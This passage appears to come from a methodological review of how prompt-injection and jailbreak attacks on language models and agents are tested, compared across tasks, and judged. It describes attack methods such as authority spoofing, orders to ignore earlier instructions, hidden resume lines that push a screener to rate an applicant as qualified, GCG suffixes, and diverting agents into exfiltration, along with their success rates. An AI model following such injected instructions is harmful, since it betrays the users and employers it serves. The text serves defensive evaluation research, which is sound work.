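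When Hong and colleagues ran one attack three times on the same 100 requests, its success rate on an open model varied by about two points. Results on models behind a company's interface can vary more, because the company may update the models without notice. This variation may explain a gap of 5 points, but gaps of 16 or 20 points suggest that the specification, the code or the target changed.

### Publishing or withholding the attack text

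Releasing the attack text makes a test easier to check. Chao and colleagues publish the prompts behind the JailbreakBench results, along with the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Other researchers can run the same prompts on another model or give the stored answers to a different judge. Earlier studies often withheld their prompts or code, which made their results impossible to repeat.

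Chao and colleagues give three reasons why they think publication does more good than harm. Most attack code is already public, search engines can find most of the information that the prompts are meant to elicit, and developers can train models to resist the published prompts. They also sent the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. The argument about search engines is weaker now than it was in 2024 because, as Timm and colleagues note, models have begun to cross their developers' own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

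Publishing an attack also makes it go out of date as a test. A popular hand-written template in JailbreakBench failed on every request to the GPT models, probably because OpenAI had already blocked it. After the release, the success rate of the published GCG suffixes on GPT models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues also attribute to likely patches. Blocking those suffixes protects users from people who copy them, but the models may not resist new suffixes from the same search, so a low score on the old ones could give false reassurance.

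MLCommons withholds much more. Maple and colleagues publish the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the judges' error rates, but not the prompts, code, judge settings or names of the chosen attacks. They argue that developers could train models on public prompts or tune them to public judges, which would raise scores without improving security. They also treat publication as irreversible, so they weigh the worst harm each item could realistically cause instead of the most likely harm. Auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see the withheld material. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

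This secrecy makes some results hard to interpret. Three of the larger models in the benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Outsiders could start to tell these explanations apart if they had the prompts and answers, but they have only the published rates, so they must wait for MLCommons or its reviewers to do it.

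The risk of misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy when a technique already appears in papers. MLCommons doesn't invent its own attacks, and Fang and colleagues' agents built eight working attacks from papers without any original code. Withholding code still slows people down when an attack is complicated. For example, GTA's success rate was nearly 49 points lower without the original code. If MLCommons published its attacks, it would also release a tested selection of prompts for open models, whose developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

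Training to the test is a concern even when the prompts are harmless, but only while the test is in use. Benchmark maintainers could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the attack files, with their first results. When a new set of attacks replaced the old one, they could release the old files if these were safe to share, and anyone could use the checksum to confirm that the files were the originals.

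FAR.AI publishes its method and overall results, and offers the full report to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. But the public version identifies some primitives only by number, so an outsider cannot tell whether another test used the same ones. With a specification sheet, testers could keep less secret. They could publish everything for a harmless request, such as the duck pond one. For a dangerous request, they could withhold the attack text and any detail that would let a reader rebuild it, and still publish the input region, attempts, helper models, settings and stopping rule.

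## Applying an attack to another document type or task

A job applicant can use a hidden line in a resume to tell a screening model that they are qualified. The same line makes no sense in a contract, which has no applicant. To test the attack on both documents, researchers have to adapt it, and they do not agree on how much they can change before it becomes a different attack. Until they agree, the separate lists of attacks for medicine, law and hiring will be hard to connect, because a technique may fail in a new field just because someone adapted it badly.

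### Four ways to define the same attack

When applying an attack to another document type or task, a tester can keep the exact text, the template, the construction, or the search method and its budget. This choice determines what the tester can conclude if the attack works on resumes but fails on contracts.

| What stays the same | What can change | What a failure on contracts would show |
|---|---|---|
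| Text | Nothing in the attack | This wording does not work on contracts, though another might |
| Template | Words in marked slots, such as a name or an action | The contracts resist the template, or the new words weakened it |
| Construction | All the wording, as long as it persuades in the same way | This version failed, perhaps only because of its wording |
| Search method and budget | The whole text | An attacker with these resources finds contracts harder |

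An attack copied word for word to another task may no longer be an attack, because the same words can be a proper instruction in a different setting. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. An AI agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary, but has acted correctly if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions. The paper therefore classifies an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system around it. Two of its nine dimensions are whether the system trusts the source and whether the injection concerns the user's topic, and nobody can determine either from the instruction alone.

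Some attack text does work across tasks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, searched for it in AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, banking, travel and team chat. They call an attack task-universal if the search optimises it over many cases at once:

*x*\* = argmax over *x* of Σᵢ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *C*(*c*ᵢ, *x*))

Here *c*ᵢ is the rest of the model's input in case *i*, *y*ᵢ is the response the attacker wants, and *C* inserts the attack text *x* into a document that the model reads. The resulting attacks also worked on tasks and domains that the search had not used. However, the version based on GCG is a template written by an optimiser, because only the tokens before and after the request stay the same across cases, and the request itself changes. Hofer and colleagues suggest that such attacks carry over partly because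 the model's input already explains how to use its tools. A model that only summarises a contract has no tools for the attack to exploit.

Templates written by people have the same kind of slots. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compares four ways of framing a request, including an authoritative order and a neutral note. Each framing has one template, which the researchers fill in with the tool to use and the destination for the data. Within a scenario, all four framings use the same tool and destination, so these cannot explain why one framing works better. The tool and destination do change between scenarios, and a model may be more likely to forward a calendar than a bank statement.

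Construction allows much more freedom. A message claiming to be from a hiring manager and one claiming to be from a senior partner at a law firm both rely on authority, even if they share no words. Damianakis and Psounis define when two injections share a construction, but only for injections with the same request and delivery. An attack on a resume and one on a contract usually make different requests, so the definition does not determine whether they share a construction.

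The last option is to keep the attacker's resources constant and let the attack's wording vary. *Learning to Inject* (2026), for example, compares search methods across AgentDojo's four domains with equivalent query budgets of 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and attacker's goal. This suits a defender who wants to know how hard a task is to attack when the attacker can use any wording.

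*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The original injections, used unchanged, succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of cases. When an attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. For GPT-5.5, the rate went from 0.49% to 65.23%. Part of the increase may come from having 64 chances instead of one, and sending the original text 64 times would test this. Even so, a low success rate for attack text taken from elsewhere is poor evidence that a task is resistant.

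Equal budgets do not guarantee equally strong attackers. In one search method, a language model writes and revises the injections. Hofer and colleagues found that the method's success depended on that model's ability and on whether its safety training made it refuse. If the model refused medical requests more often than travel requests, medical tasks would look safer than they are.

### LongPIBench and its four tasks

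*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kinds of injection on four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a resume, summarising an email thread and reviewing a code change. GPT-5 wrote 100 long documents for each task. The benchmark also has real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron.

By default, the attacker wants a review score of 8 or 9 out of 9, a verdict that the applicant is qualified, a particular link in the email summary, or approval of the code. Six attacks are written by hand. The simplest is the request alone. Four others add a line break, a claim that the task is already finished, an order to ignore earlier instructions, or all three. The sixth, authority spoofing, attributes the request to someone in charge, such as the conference committee, a hiring manager or a senior engineer.

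The table gives success rates on the synthetic documents for three of the eight models.

| Task | Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | None | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| | Plain request | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| | Authority spoofing | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Resume screening | None | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| | Plain request | 100% | 58% | 18% |
| | Authority spoofing | 100% | 100% | 98% |
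| Email summary | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Plain request | 21% | 91% | 0% |
| | Authority spoofing | 70% | 97% | 68% |
| Code review | None | 13% | 26% | 27% |
| | Plain request | 34% | 75% | 30% |
| | Authority spoofing | 87% | 94% | 86% |

The task that looks most vulnerable depends on both the attack and the model. On GPT-4.1, the plain request succeeded far more often on papers than on resumes, but authority spoofing succeeded more often on resumes. The plain request worked much better on resumes than on emails for Llama, while the reverse was true for Qwen. These models are old, but newer ones are still vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when there was no attack.

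Authority spoofing has advantages over the plain request besides its appeal to authority. The version for paper review also lists awards, threatens to invalidate the review, answers possible objections and states the desired score three times, whereas the plain request is one sentence. For the other tasks, Liu and colleagues used "similar patterns" with different people in charge. The results show that this broad kind of attack can work on all four tasks, but not which part makes it effective. The exact wording can matter a great deal even within one task. In tests of paper review on Gemini 3 Flash, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) finds that wording has the largest effect of the factors tested, and that the strongest version nearly determines the outcome.

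Liu and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama. Optimising the text separately for each document gave success rates of 100% for papers and resumes, 81% for emails and 92% for code. Optimising one reusable string for each task gave 100% for papers and resumes, 71% for emails and 87% for code, almost the same rates as authority spoofing. Each string was reused on other documents for the same task, so this experiment does not test whether it would work on another task.

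### Layout, position and goal

Liu and colleagues use "template" to mean the layout of a document, such as a conference's required paper style, not the wording of an attack. Layout made little difference. Across four layouts, authority spoofing worked on all papers and resumes, 70% to 81% of emails, and 75% to 87% of code changes. With 100 documents per layout, each rate can be off by up to about 10 points, so much of this variation could be chance. The results for papers and resumes provide little evidence either way, because a layout that helps the attacker cannot raise a rate that is already 100%.

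The attack's position mattered most in code review, where the success rate rose from 53% on the first line to 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. For papers, it rose from 92% in the introduction to 100% in the methodology and conclusion. For emails, it rose from 62% to 71% and 70%, a difference that could be due to chance, and for resumes it stayed at 100%.

The "middle" of a resume is the work experience, while the "middle" of an email is halfway through the attachment, so moving the injection also changes the kind of text around it. A rule based on word count would be easier to apply everywhere, but it might put the injection where no real attacker would. The effect of position can also differ between tests of the same task. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that injections work substantially better at the bottom of a paper than at the top or in the middle, while Liu and colleagues found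 no difference between the middle and the end.

The attacker's goal had the largest effect of the three. The figures below match the benchmark's earlier results for Qwen3-8B, not those for its default model, Llama.

| Task | Goal | Plain request | Authority spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Score of 8 or 9 | 100% | 100% |
| | Only minor weaknesses | 100% | 100% |
| | No weaknesses | 90% | 99% |
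| Resume screening | Applicant is qualified | 58% | 100% |
| | Applicant has enough experience | 100% | 100% |
| | Applicant has the required degree | 64% | 100% |
| Email summary | Include a link | 91% | 97% |
| | Draft a reply that says yes | 24% | 70% |
| | Draft a reply that says no | 9% | 93% |
| Code review | Approve the change | 75% | 94% |
| | Only minor comments | 0% | 100% |
| | No comments | 97% | 100% |

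With the plain request, the success rate for code review ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the attacker's goal. That range is wider than the range across tasks with the default goals, which was 58% to 100%. Because every task has its own goals, a difference between resumes and emails in *LongPIBench* may come from what the attacker asks for rather than from the document. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) makes the related point that, in security tests in general, resistance to attacks with one goal does not establish resistance to attacks with others.

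A benchmark could avoid this problem by making similar requests on every dataset. *PIArena* (2026) provides common software for running attacks on many datasets, and according to Liu and colleagues it applies one set of request types across them. This makes the comparisons cleaner but the requests less realistic. For example, an attacker who submits a paper wants a good review, and making the model do an unrelated task would not help.

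Some combined goals are not realistic either. Liu and colleagues tried to use a single injection to achieve all three goals for a task, and succeeded on 90% of papers, 100% of resumes, 48% of emails and 65% of code changes. For emails, success meant a draft reply containing both the phrase for yes and the phrase for no, which would be of little use to an attacker.

### Differences within a document type

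Liu and colleagues say that the results on real documents closely match those on synthetic ones, but resumes are a large exception. Authority spoofing worked on all the synthetic resumes for both Llama and Qwen, but on only 42% of the real ones. It worked on all the real papers, emails and code changes. The real applicants may have been less suitable for the job, since none passed without an attack, compared with 7% or 8% of the synthetic ones. If so, "resume" is too broad a category for comparing attacks, and testers should also record how far the result without an attack is from the one the attacker wants.

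Length can matter too, especially when a defence is present. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack and model the same and changed how much of the paper the model read. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, the attack never succeeded when the model read only the abstract. The success rate was 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. Against the undefended model, it was 92% to 98% at every length. A tester who tried the attack on short abstracts and then on full contracts could mistake this effect of length for a difference between academic and legal text.

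### Compliance documents and the effect of the request

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) uses the same types of request across six industrial tasks in which a model reads a technical document and produces a structured record. Injections succeeded in 65.1% of the 3,000 trials that included one. The rate was 70.4% for product records and for quality-control reports, 64.0% for chemical safety summaries and for maintenance orders, 62.8% for supplier bids, and 59.0% for customs forms.

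Differences between requests, which Watson and colleagues call payloads, were larger. They placed each injection either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The table's last column shows how many percentage points placement at the end added. The two entries marked "about" are calculated from the study's averages.

| Payload | What it asks for | Range across the six tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gain at the end of the prompt |
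|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify | Replace true information with false | 74% to 97% | 100% | 45% | about 14 |
| Suppress | Leave out required information | 27% to 78% | about 63% | 5% | 22 |
| Schema break | Use a different format | 61% to 71% | 46% | 1% | 10 |
| Exfiltrate | Reveal information that should stay out | 61% to 71% | 40% | 2% | 14 |
| Override | Ignore some instructions and do something else | 36% to 58% | 30% | 0% | 21 |

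Watson and colleagues conclude that the payload appears to matter more than the domain. This holds for average success rates, which differed by 11 points between tasks but more between payloads. Override succeeded in 48% of trials overall, exfiltration in 65%, and schema breaks in 66%. The other two payloads averaged about 73%, with falsification the higher of the two. The model mattered even more, with average rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

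The task averages hide large differences, though. Maintenance orders had the highest success rate of any task for falsification (97%) and override (58%), but the lowest for suppression (27%). Because these largely cancel out, the task's average of 64.0% looks unremarkable. For suppression alone, success rates differed by as much as 51 points between tasks. An attacker trying to hide a fault from a maintenance planner would care much more about the suppression results than about the average.

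The six tasks also cover a narrow range of domains. All of them turn an industrial document into a structured record, so they differ less than resume screening and contract advice do. Each task has only five documents, one written by each of the models under test, so the lower rate for customs forms could come from those particular documents rather than from customs work in general.

Success is also easier to achieve for some payloads than for others. A program checked the outputs for signs specific to each payload, such as a planted phrase. A model can leave out information without being attacked, so the suppression rate needs to be compared with the rate of ordinary omissions. Watson and colleagues made 150 runs without injections but did not evaluate whether those outputs were correct. Their results support the narrower claim that, across six similar tasks, the type of request made more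 difference on average than the task did.

Anyone repeating the study would also need to resolve two discrepancies. Five models, six tasks, five documents, two positions, five payloads and three versions of each payload would give 4,500 trials, not 3,000, which would fit only two versions of each payload. The list of models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but the results are for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Attacks with the same label seldom read alike

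Damianakis and Psounis provide evidence that attacks with the same construction do not necessarily have similar wording, so a test of one may not stand in for the others. They used a language model to convert each of the 4,663 benchmark templates they had labelled into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. They told the model to represent the rhetorical strategy and not the topic. A program then grouped the templates into clusters without seeing their PIAtlas labels.

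The table shows how often two templates fell in the same cluster. One analysis reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and used ten clusters, and the other used the full embeddings and 33 clusters.

| Pair of templates | Map, 10 clusters | Full embeddings, 33 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Same techniques, same benchmark | 97.8% | 47.8% |
| Different techniques, same benchmark | 39.3% | 9.3% |
| Same techniques, different benchmarks | 0.3% | 0.2% |
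| Different techniques, different benchmarks | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Any two templates | 14.9% | 4.8% |

The 97.8% figure overstates how good the labels are. It falls by half in the full analysis, and one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five pieces of wording with 400 tool names, so many of the matching pairs are nearly the same text. Templates from different benchmarks were no more likely to share a cluster if they used the same techniques. This result is more dependable because the figure stays close to zero in both analyses.

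This is likely because each benchmark has its own style of writing. For example, Agent Security Bench and another dataset, TaskTracker, both have large clusters of plain commands with added emphasis, but the two clusters are separate. The technique labels often differ from a human annotator's, so some pairs labelled with the same techniques don't actually share them. Those errors cannot explain the difference, because they also affect pairs within a benchmark, and those pairs shared clusters much more often when their labels matched.

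An embedding measures how similar texts are, not how they affect the model under attack, so two differently worded appeals to authority might still succeed equally often, but this has to be tested. If an appeal to authority succeeds more often in a resume benchmark than in a contract benchmark, the wording could explain the whole difference. A shared template with written rules for filling its slots is therefore safer than a shared label for comparing document types. To draw a conclusion about a construction, testers need several templates for it and should use all of them on every document type.

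### Separating a weak attack from a resistant task

When an attack fails on a new task, the attack may be weak or the task may be hard to attack. One test isn't enough to tell which. Researchers can find out with a crossed design, in which they test every attack on every combination of document type and task.

It also needs a control, like the comparison run in the duck-pond specification. In *LongPIBench*, GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes both without an attack and with the plain request, so the attack made no measurable difference. An injection can even backfire. In a test described in *The Injection Paradox*, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a brand among its top two choices in 54% of cases, but in none of 50 trials after researchers planted an injection in one of the brand's four documents. Without the 54% baseline, the model would seem to have ignored the injection.

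Suppose testers have 100 resumes and 100 contracts, and two tasks that suit both: summarising the document and extracting its key facts into a table. They add one of three sentences to the last line of the body text. The control sentence states that there is a duck pond near the office and contains no request. The second is a plain request for the model to mention the pond. The third makes the same request and adds that the user's manager wants it. They run every document through both tasks with each sentence, giving 1,200 outputs. The invented percentages below show how often the output mentions the pond.

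| Document | Task | Control | Plain request | Request with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | Summary | 2% | 22% | 62% |
| Resume | Extraction | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Contract | Summary | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Contract | Extraction | 0% | 5% | 45% |

For attack *a*, document type *d* and task *t*, the effect of the attack is

*E*(*a*, *d*, *t*) = *r*(*a*, *d*, *t*) − *r*(0, *d*, *t*)

where *r* is the rate at which the pond appears and 0 stands for the control sentence. In summaries, the plain request seems to work better on contracts (40%) than on resumes (22%). Subtracting the control gives an effect of 20 points for both, so the apparent difference comes from how often the model mentions the pond unprompted.

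The plain request alone gives rates of 4% and 5% for extraction, which could make extraction look resistant. On contracts, adding the third sentence raises the rate to 45%, so the low rate there came from a weak attack. On resumes, the third sentence adds 60 points for summaries but only 10 for extraction. The attack can work on resumes and it can work on extraction, but it does badly on extraction from resumes. Testing only contracts would have missed this, and extraction would have looked resistant in general if only resumes had been tested.

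An attack's effect can reasonably be measured by subtraction or as a share of the outputs it could still change. The third sentence adds 60 percentage points to the rate at which both kinds of summary mention a pond. Without it, 80% of the contract summaries and 98% of the resume summaries did not mention one, so its effect as a share is 75% for contracts and 61% for resumes. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results and publish the underlying rates.

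A small difference, such as 4 mentions in 100 outputs against none, could be chance. If testers use the same documents for every sentence, they can count how many outputs changed in each direction. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) does this for AI agents that browse the web, with 9,449 pairs of runs on the same task, one clean and one attacked. The agent succeeded only in the clean run in 29.1% of pairs, and only in the attacked run in 5.5%. The second figure gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Testers should also use several wordings of each sentence, including the control, so that the result does not depend on one phrase.

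Some combinations of case and attack type may be impossible to test fairly. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) holds the task, attacker, source, position and harmful outcome constant and changes only the planted content. Of 540 planned combinations, 466 had at least one attack that met the researchers' conditions. Leaving the other 74 empty is better than filling them with attacks that do not fit, but it makes averages harder to compare. *INFUSE* (2026), which compares success rates by task across 19 models, warns that the tasks differ in difficulty and in which attacks can be used on them. A task could have a low average just because the strongest attacks cannot be used on it. Comparing only the attacks that can be used on every task avoids this problem but leaves some attacks out.

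In the invented example, two fixed sentences fail on resume extraction, but a better sentence might work. The testers could next search for one on all four combinations, using the same budget for each and giving the control sentence the same number of attempts. If the search succeeded on resume extraction as often as elsewhere, the original sentences failed there because of their wording. If it failed only on resume extraction, the testers would have much better evidence that the task is resistant, at least to an attacker with that budget.

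## Defining and judging success in each dataset

In the duck-pond test, an attack succeeds if the output mentions the pond, and a program can check this by searching for the words. Most attackers want something harder to check, and what they want depends on the system. A chatbot writes text, a screening tool gives scores, an extraction tool fills in fields and an agent takes actions, so testers need a different rule for judging success on each.

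| What the attacker wants | Example | How testers can check | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | A chatbot explains how to make a weapon | A person, a classifier or a model reads the answer | Whether agreeing to help is enough, or the text must be usable |
| A changed score | A weak resume gets a high rating | Score the same resume without the attack | How large a change counts |
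| A false field | A record shows ten years of experience instead of two | Compare the field with the correct value | Whether the false entry counts if no decision changes |
| A completed action | An agent emails a file to a stranger | Inspect the mailbox afterwards | Whether an unfinished or reversed action counts |

Some tests use an artificial goal that a program can recognise. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes models trained to resist injections, uses one benchmark in which each injection has a witness word. The word almost always appears in the output if the model follows the injection, and almost never otherwise. This check is easy to run and reliable, but it shows only that the model followed an instruction. On two benchmarks for agents, the same paper counts malicious tool calls and completed attacks instead. Averaging these success rates would mean little, because each counts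 a different event.

### When an attack on a resume succeeds

Resume screening shows how much the rule matters. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes a defence and a benchmark that compares each altered resume *d* with its clean original *c*. If *s* is the screening score out of 100, the attack succeeds when at least one of three conditions holds:

obeyed(*d*) or *s*(*d*) > *s*(*c*) + 10 or promoted(*d*)

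"Obeyed" means the screener followed an instruction in the resume, and "promoted" means the verdict rose to the most favourable class. The control is the original resume, without hidden text, since a good applicant may score 85 either way.

Under this rule, a rise from 62 to 75 counts as a success. A rise from 62 to 70 counts only if the resume also moves to the best verdict or the screener obeyed an instruction. A resume that already scores 90 or more cannot gain more than 10 points, so if it also has the best verdict, the attack can succeed only if the screener obeys an instruction. That would count as a success even though the outcome stayed the same, which conflicts with Barach's aim of measuring changed outcomes. Reporting the three conditions separately would avoid this problem.

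The benchmark cannot show how often the conditions would disagree in practice, because its screener is a simple program, not a language model. The program gives 100 points and the best verdict whenever it finds an instruction from the applicant among the employer's instructions, and it ignores instructions inside a section marked as candidate data. All 72 attacks therefore succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it, but Barach warns that the marking would be only partly effective with a real model. A real model's scores can also vary between runs, so testers could score each clean resume several times to see how often its score rises by more than 10 points by chance.

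Many hiring systems extract details such as years of experience before they score a resume, so a false number can raise the score even if the resume contains no instructions to the model. The score comparison would detect this if the gain were large enough. These attacks also need a check of the field itself, which would detect a false entry even if the score did not change. The benchmark does not yet include such attacks.

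### Measuring success by rank

An applicant may care more about ranking above other applicants than about the score. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures rank gain, the number of places a resume rises when it contains an injection. It counts a rise of even one place as a success.

Two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. All ten had five years of experience in one pool, while in the other, five had ten years and five had five. One resume at a time received either a sentence praising the applicant or an instruction to rank the applicant above everyone else. The table gives the average number of places gained and the success rate over 100 rounds.

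| Pool | Injected resume | Model | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 (86.2%) | 4.09 (85.4%) |
| Equal | Any | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 (7.4%) | 2.36 (59.7%) |
| Mixed | Stronger | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.46 (59.2%) | 1.96 (79.0%) |
| Mixed | Weaker | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 (41.0%) | 6.50 (93.2%) |
| Mixed | Stronger | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 (13.6%) | 1.03 (49.0%) |
| Mixed | Weaker | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 (6.8%) | 2.64 (45.6%) |

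These gains depend on how far a resume can rise. If a model normally ranks the five stronger applicants first, they can gain at most two places on average, and the weaker five can gain at most seven. On DeepSeek, the instruction therefore took both groups nearly to the top, although the weaker group gained more than three times as many places. Five resumes out of ten cannot have an average rank worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places put the weaker applicants at an average rank of 1.5 or better. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they write that injections can "occasionally" lift weaker applicants above stronger ones.

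The average gain and the success rate can also suggest different conclusions about the same attack. In the equal pool, praise rarely worked on GPT-4o-mini, but the average gain was still 0.64, so the successful resumes must have risen by at least 8.6 places on average, out of a possible nine. In the mixed pool, praise moved weaker applicants up in 6.8% of GPT-4o-mini's rankings, even though their average rank got slightly worse. The success rate ignores resumes that fell, so some of those successes may be random reshuffling.

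Rank gain also depends on what the other applicants do. On DeepSeek, the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the resumes contained an injection. If all ten resumes contain one, the average gain must be zero even if the model obeys every injection, because there are still only ten places. Under Barach's rule, obeying all ten would count as ten successes. Rank gain is suited to measuring whether cheating helps applicants, and obedience to measuring whether they can control the system. An employer who interviews three people might prefer to count only moves into the top three.

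### Diverting an agent and completing the attack

An injection can divert an AI agent from the user's task without getting it to finish the attacker's. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures both outcomes for agents that use copies of Reddit and the software site GitLab. An attack succeeds at the intermediate level if the agent starts on the attacker's task at any point. It succeeds end to end only if the site's final state shows that the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

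Attacks diverted an agent built on OpenAI's older o1 model in 86% of cases, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", because diverted agents often made mistakes before they could complete that goal. A more capable agent that was just as easy to divert would do more damage. Part of the gap could also come from the judging, since a language model decides whether the agent was diverted, while a program checks the final state to decide whether the attacker's goal was met.

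A low rate at both levels could mean that the agent never read the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a WASP task in which the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue. The agent can do this without reading the issue, which contains the attacker's text. The researchers replaced the task with one in which the correct comment depends on what the issue says.

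*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on nine simulated websites and recorded whether they clicked an injected button or link. Agents clicked in 52.4% of pop-up attacks, and 17.1% of these attacks achieved their goal. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol clicked in only 1.9% and 4.1% of all attacks placed on web pages, which suggests that they resist these attacks rather than lack the skill to follow them. But when the attacker's text was part of the user's message, attacks on both agents succeeded about a third of the time. Attacks in the user's message have no button to click, so they count towards the overall success rate but not the click rate, which is why Claude Sonnet 5.5's overall success rate (15.2%) is higher than its click rate.

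Huang and colleagues count an attack only if its effect remains when the agent stops, and they record effects that the agent undoes separately. This works for a changed account setting, which the agent can restore, but less well for a public post, which people may read before the agent deletes it. Failed attacks can also harm the user. The agents completed 61.9% of the users' tasks without an attack and 44.4% with one. Attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, but some successful attacks leave the user's task intact, so the drop in completed tasks is larger than that rate might suggest.

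*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* offers a finer measure than two levels. 

The 2026 paper scores how far an agent gets through a known sequence of tool calls that would complete the attack. The score distinguishes an agent that stops at the first step from one that stops just before the last, but an agent may reach the same goal through a different sequence of calls.

### Eight judges on the same answers

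A program can check a rank or a mailbox to see whether an attack succeeded, but a person or a model has to judge whether text is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 report an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counts as harmful.

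To see how much the judge matters, the researchers applied eight judges to the same answers. They generated the answers by running GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, on two old models with 520 harmful requests each. One researcher labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes. The table compares each judge with those labels.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
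|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
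| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 answers by Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look weaker, while OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look weaker. The human labels show little difference between the models. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so a reader who relied on a significance test could still wrongly conclude that Llama 3 is weaker.

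Some judges disagreed because their definitions of harm differ. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Other disagreements were errors. OpenAI Moderation receives the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

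The human labels also depend on whether content must be capable of causing harm to count as a success. Wan and colleagues counted steps towards making a weapon even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to focus on whether the model complied, even if the content would fail in practice. A fake news story that is an obvious joke could therefore be a failure in the first study and a success in the second. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, so they treat their labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

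When a judge gives a score, the success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5 without stated criteria, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Large differences between attacks remained under all these choices. Under every judge, an attack that edits the model's internals to suppress refusals had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's.

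### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Let *a* be the true attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker met under the testers' rule. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

A judge can record a success in two ways. It can recognise a real one, which happens in a share TPR × *a* of all cases, or raise a false alarm, which happens in a share FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives the formula in Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

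expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, so *a* is 0.5. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 correctly labels 450 successes and mislabels 150 failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 0.60. A judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 correctly labels 380 successes and mislabels 80 failures, which gives 0.46. Both judges label 800 of the 1,000 attacks correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but their measured rates differ by 14 percentage points.

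Using one judge for every model does not make a comparison fair if the judge is less accurate on some models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a single judge makes different errors on two equally vulnerable models, so one appears weaker. This also happened with real answers in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. The HarmBench classifier recognised 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews.

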